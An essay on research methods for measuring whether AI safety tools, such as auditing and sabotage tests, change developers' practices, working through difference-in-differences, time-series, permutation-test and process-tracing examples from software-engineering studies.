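In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) mainly analysed 32,111 of the site's model cards, which are short descriptions of a model's training, uses and limitations, averaging only 191 words. They also ran an experiment in which they added detailed cards to 42 models that previously had no card or one of at most 100 words, and measured how their downloads changed.

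All 42 were among the site's 5,000 most downloaded models. A Hugging Face employee, who was also one of the paper's authors, wrote the cards, which took about 40 minutes each and averaged nearly 600 words. The team uploaded 26 cards in one week of November 2022 and 16 the week after. As a control group, it randomly drew 92 models that met the same conditions and left them alone. It then compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the uploads:

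| | Models given a card | Change in their downloads | 95% confidence interval | Change in control models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | 26 | +2.2% | −1.5% to +5.9% | +2.4% |
| Second batch | 16 | +29.0% | +10.6% to +47.5% | Not significant |

The cards made no visible difference in the first batch. Across all 42 models the average increase was about 12%, so citing only the second batch's 29% leaves out the weaker result. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch, and they also mention the small sample. The small sample seems a more likely reason for the difference, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and the control models were online during the same holiday.

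The researchers also don't say that they randomly chose which models got a card, and they call for larger randomised studies. The journal version, *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (2024), omits the experiment from its abstract and puts the results in a supplementary figure, which seems appropriate for such uncertain evidence.

Even a clear result would have revealed little about safety practice. Downloads measure how much people use a model, and the developers did nothing differently because someone else wrote the cards. A card that warned people away from an unsuitable model would have counted as a failure by reducing downloads. To study practice, researchers would have to give a safety tool to some developers and record how their own testing changed.

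### Before and after, with a control group

When researchers can't decide who gets a tool, they can compare the change among its users with the change among similar non-users. This method is called difference in differences:

effect = (users after − users before) − (non-users after − non-users before)

Baltes, Knack and colleagues (2018), in *(No) Influence of Continuous Integration on the Commit Activity in GitHub Projects*, show why the second bracket matters. They studied 93 open-source projects that had started using Travis CI, a service for continuous integration (CI). The median share of code changes that merged other work rose from 0.14 in the year before to 0.19 in the year after. Other researchers had found a similar rise. But in 60 projects with no sign of CI, the share rose from 0.12 to 0.19 over a comparable period. Subtracting the medians gives a rough estimate of the effect:

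(0.19 − 0.14) − (0.19 − 0.12) = −0.02

An apparent benefit of continuous integration (CI) becomes slightly negative. Baltes and colleagues conclude that CI alone probably didn't cause the rise in merging, and that projects may simply merge more as they grow.

The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that users and non-users would have changed by the same amount if nobody had adopted the tool. Researchers can't test this directly, but they can choose similar non-users and check whether the two groups were moving together beforehand. He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, did both for Cursor, an AI coding tool. They matched 806 projects that adopted it with 1,380 that did not, using six months of each project's history, and found no significant difference in trend before adoption.

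After adopting Cursor, projects added about 29% more lines of code than expected (standard error 14 points), and the complexity of their code rose by 42% (standard error 8 points). They added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but this gain disappeared after two months. A safety tool could easily show the same pattern, with a burst of testing after launch and little change a year later, so a study should follow developers long enough to detect a decline.

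He et al. identified adopters by a settings file that Cursor users can add to a project. The file shows that somebody set the tool up, but not how much anyone used it. Similarly, a tool's name in a system card doesn't show how much the developer used the tool.

### Interrupted time series

If everyone gets a tool at once, there may be no non-users to compare with. Researchers can then use an interrupted time series, in which they take many measurements before the release, project the trend forward and compare the projection with what happened.

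*Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (2022) used it to study Dependabot, a bot that proposes updates when a project relies on old versions of other packages. The study measured how far behind 613 projects were, every 15 days from 90 days before adoption to 90 days after:

| Time | Average delay in using the latest versions |
|---|---|
| 90 days before adoption | 73.7 days |
| Day of adoption | 49.0 days |
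| 90 days after adoption | 25.4 days |

Half of the 48-day fall in the delay came before the projects adopted Dependabot, so a simple before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute the whole fall to the bot. The delay was already shrinking in 216 of the projects. Allowing for this earlier trend, the study estimates a sudden drop of 31 days at adoption. The average fell by only 24 days over the following 90 days, so either the model's straight lines fit poorly or part of the drop had already happened by the day of adoption. Maintainers who decide to clean up a project may update its packages by hand and switch on the bot in the same week. Without a control group, the study can't separate the bot's effect from the effect of that decision.

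In November 2017, GitHub began to alert projects that relied on packages with known security holes. To estimate the effect, Fischer, Höbenreich and Grossklags (2023), in *The Effectiveness of Security Interventions on GitHub*, used changes to packages with no known holes as a control series, since the alerts shouldn't have affected those changes. From this series, their model predicted 1,126 security updates without the alerts. They counted 2,806, which is 149% more than predicted.

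The prediction is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 66 to 2,186 updates. Fischer and colleagues report that the increase was between 55% and 243%, but they calculate both percentages by dividing by 1,126, the midpoint of that interval. If people would have made 2,186 updates without the alerts, the alerts added only 28%.

GitHub's later security features had smaller effects. Automated updates, which maintainers had to switch on, came with an estimated further increase of 32%, but the interval ran from −34% to 97%. A tool that scans code for flaws reduced one kind of vulnerability in JavaScript by about 2% and had no significant effect on the Python flaws in the study. The alerts were on by default and the scanner was not, which is weak evidence that a safety tool may do more if it runs automatically than if each team has to set it up, because the features also differed in other ways.

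### What transfers to AI developers

The same reasoning applies to any developer, but data on frontier developers are much harder to get than data on open-source projects, which keep a public, dated record of nearly every change. A frontier developer may publish only a few system cards a year, which is too few to fit a trend. The company could run an interrupted time series analysis on its internal test logs. To study a new sabotage audit, for example, it could use the number of biology tests as a control series. But if staff stopped doing biology tests to make time for the audit, the control series would fall and the audit's effect would look too large.

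Results can also depend heavily on the method. *The Effects of Continuous Integration on Software Development* (2021), a review of earlier research, describes three studies of whether CI helps projects merge proposed changes faster. The first, of 40 projects, found that it does. The second, of 77, found no apparent effect, and the third, of 87, found that merging may take longer. The review suggests that project age may explain part of the disagreement, since older projects tend to merge more slowly with or without CI.

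The choice of outcome matters too. An earlier study of 2,422 software packages found that those with better security practices had more vulnerabilities. *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (Zahan and Williams, 2025) examined about 147,000 packages, counted vulnerabilities more completely, allowed for differences such as age and size, and found that packages with better practices had fewer vulnerabilities. A study of safety tools could go wrong in a similar way if its outcome were the number of problems reported in a system card. A developer that tests more will usually find more problems, so a good tool could make the developer's models look worse.

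### The limit set by small numbers

When few developers adopt a tool, one unusual case can determine the result. *Software Composition Analysis and Supply Chain Security in Apache Projects* (Nocera, Vegas and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 projects that adopted a free security scanner with 80 that did not. Over 264 days, the number of vulnerabilities fell by an average of 3.4 in the projects that adopted it and rose by an average of 0.75 in the others, a difference of about 4.1 (95% interval 0.3 to 7.9).

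But results varied far more among the adopters, with a standard deviation of 17 compared with 2 for the other group. The figures would be roughly the same if one project had removed 72 vulnerabilities and the other 17 had each gained about 0.7, much like the projects without the scanner. The published averages don't show whether this happened, and checking would require the result for each project.

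There are even fewer frontier developers. Suppose a researcher records how many sabotage tests each of eight developers added in the year after an auditing tool came out, and the only developer that adopted the tool added the most. If the tool had no effect and each developer was equally likely to be the adopter, there would still be a 1 in 8 chance of this result.

This is the idea behind a permutation test. The researcher reassigns the label "adopter" in every possible way and counts how many of the assignments give a result at least as favourable to the tool as the real one. That share is the one-sided p-value. It can't be smaller than 1 divided by the number of possible assignments:

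| Adopters among eight developers | Possible sets of adopters | Smallest possible one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1/8 = 0.125 |
| 2 | 28 | 1/28 = 0.036 |
| 3 | 56 | 1/56 = 0.018 |
| 4 | 70 | 1/70 = 0.014 |

Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. With one adopter among eight developers, no result can meet that standard, however much the adopter's testing increased. Meeting it would take more than 20 developers, but only about a dozen publish safety frameworks. Collecting more system cards from the same eight companies wouldn't help, because cards from one company are not independent.

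With four adopters, the p-value reaches 1/70 only if all four added more tests than every non-adopter. Even then, it shows only that coincidence is an unlikely explanation. The calculation assumes every set of four was equally likely to adopt, which is false if the developers most interested in testing adopt first. Other confounds could produce the same result.

### Process tracing

A researcher who has only one or two adopters can study each in depth using process tracing, a method common in political science. The researcher sets out rival explanations of a single case, works out what evidence each would leave, and looks for that evidence.

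xAI's audit of Grok 4.20, which it built from Petri, would be a good case for someone with access to the company's files. The documents could distinguish at least four explanations:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Petri's release led xAI to test for sabotage | A plan from after the release that proposes the test and gives Petri as the reason | A sabotage test that xAI was already running |
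| xAI was about to build its own audit | A design or budget from before the release | No mention of audits until someone suggested Petri |
| A law or policy required the test | A compliance checklist that includes sabotage | A decision to test that came before any legal advice |
| A new employee brought the method | A proposal from someone who had built audits elsewhere | A proposal from staff who had never done one |

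More than one explanation may be true. A law might have made xAI want a sabotage test, while Petri let it start six months sooner. Evidence helps to the extent that it is more likely under one explanation than under the others. xAI's statement that it built the audit from Petri 2.0 is evidence that it used the tool, but it does little to show what caused the audit, since xAI could have written the same sentence under any of the four explanations.

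Researchers can put numbers on this with Bayes' rule. Suppose that before seeing any documents, a researcher thinks there is a 0.3 probability that a tool changed a company's practice. The researcher then finds a dated plan that gives the tool as the reason for a new test. Suppose the probability of finding such a plan is 0.6 if the tool changed practice and 0.1 if it did not. The updated probability is:

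(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.25 = 0.72

Out of 100 similar cases, the tool would have changed practice in 30, and 18 of those would have a plan like this. Of the other 70, 7 would also have one. The tool would therefore have changed practice in 18 of the 25 cases with a plan.

Ideally, the 0.3 would come from studies of earlier cases. If three of ten similar releases had changed practice, 0.3 would be a reasonable starting point. Few such studies exist, so in practice the number will be a judgment, preferably from several people who know the industry and don't all like the tool. To estimate the other two probabilities, the researcher could check how often the company's plans gave the real reason for tests whose origin is already known. The 0.1 shouldn't be zero, because staff sometimes cite a well-known tool to win approval for something they already wanted to do.

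Someone who wants a particular answer can get it by adjusting these numbers:

| Change to the calculation | Probability that the tool changed practice |
|---|---|
| None | 72% |
| Start from 0.1 instead of 0.3 | 40% |
| Raise the chance of finding the plan without an effect from 0.1 to 0.3 | 46% |
| Count a second document that only repeats the first as new evidence | 94% |
| Search for a plan and find none | 16% |

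The last row is the easiest to leave out. A toolmaker that publishes the cases where it found a helpful document but omits the failed searches will make its tool look far more influential than it is. Researchers should therefore record their starting probabilities and the documents they plan to look for before they open the files, then report every search. They should also publish the result calculated from a sceptic's starting probabilities. If reasonable starting points give results from 40% to 72%, reporting that range is more honest than reporting a single figure.

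### What a toolmaker can arrange before release

After a tool is public, researchers have to reconstruct earlier practice from memory and incomplete records. The tool's maker can avoid much of this by planning the measurement before the release.

The cheapest step is a baseline survey in which the tool's maker, or preferably an outside researcher, asks developers how they tested their latest model. The interview questions described earlier would work with little change. The survey should include developers that seem unlikely to adopt the tool, because they may become the control group, and it should be repeated with everyone after six and twelve months. The first round has to come before any private previews. The AI Security Institute used Petri before the tool's public release, so a survey on release day would have recorded some of Petri's effects as part of the baseline. For a similar reason,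 He and colleagues left the month before adoption out of their check on earlier trends, since some developers might have tried Cursor before adding the settings file.

The maker can also stagger access. GitHub did this by accident when it launched its coding assistant Copilot with support for the programming language Python but not R. *The Impact of Large Language Models on Open-source Innovation* (2024) used R packages as a control group for Python packages. According to He and colleagues, new Python releases increased by about 18% in a comparison of this kind.

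Anyone can download an open-source safety tool once it is public, but its maker could still get better evidence by randomising early access, training or engineering help. Suppose eight frontier developers agree to take part. If the maker helps four at random first and the other four six months later, there are 70 possible assignments. With four waves of two developers there are 2,520, which allows a much smaller p-value. However, the effect would have to be large and quick to be detectable, and staff at different companies talk to one another, so developers still waiting might copy the idea.

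Larger trials are possible with small companies that build on existing models. Suppose 200 of them apply for free help with setting up a guard model, and its maker randomly chooses 100 to receive it. Six months later, 25 of those 100 filter their chatbots' answers, compared with 10 of the other 100. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 25. The analysis should count all 100 companies that were offered help, including any that ignored the offer, because dropping those would leave only the keenest. Such a trial would give good evidence about small companies but very little about frontier developers.

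Some developers may also agree to share usage data. *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* (2024) used Copilot data that GitHub had totalled by project to distinguish 5,687 projects that used Copilot from 3,557 that did not. Download counts and settings files could not have separated them as reliably. A safety tool could offer to send a monthly report of its version, the number of runs and which built-in tests they used. The report would not need to include prompts, scores or model names. On an isolated network, staff could export the same summary as a file and read it before sending it.

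Finally, the tool's maker can write a standard line and ask developers to include it in their system cards. It would give the tool's name, its version and any changes, as in this invented example, "Petri 3.0, default judge, 40 added scenarios". Such a line would have resolved most of the questions about xAI's modified version of MASK. The maker should encourage the same line for rival tools, and ideally start before the release. Otherwise, mentions of the new tool could rise only because developers had begun to disclose more.

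### Privacy and secrecy

Companies will have reasons to withhold usage reports, which could reveal an upcoming model release or a particular risk that worries the company. Delaying the reports by six months and sending them to an independent researcher, who publishes only totals, would reduce the problem. But totals offer little protection in a group of eight. If the researcher reports that seven of eight developers run sabotage tests, rivals will probably guess which one doesn't. Some results may have to stay private, or wait until more companies have joined.

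Companies may also worry that naming a tool helps people attack their models. Someone who knows that a developer used an old version of a test could look for behaviour that this version misses. That risk is a fair reason to withhold the exact scenarios, and sometimes to delay naming the version until the developer has moved to a newer one. It is a weaker reason to withhold the tool's name, since anyone can already download and study the popular tools.

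Data collection might put developers off the tool, because security teams dislike software that sends information out of the company. The maker should leave reporting off by default and publish the reporting code, so a company can check what leaves its network. Companies that switch reporting on will probably be more open than the rest. The maker can estimate how much this biases the data by asking the others a single question, such as whether they ran the tool on their latest model.

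Delayed access raises an ethical objection, because some developers would go without a safety tool for months. If the maker has only two engineers to help eight companies, most will have to wait anyway, and a lottery is a fair way to choose the order. But if the tool fixes a known and serious danger, the maker should release it to everyone and rely on the baseline survey.

Lawyers may also object to the survey, because a written answer that a company didn't run a test could turn up in a lawsuit. Researchers can't promise that a court will never demand the answers, but they can leave test results and unreleased models out of the survey and delete company names after the last follow-up.
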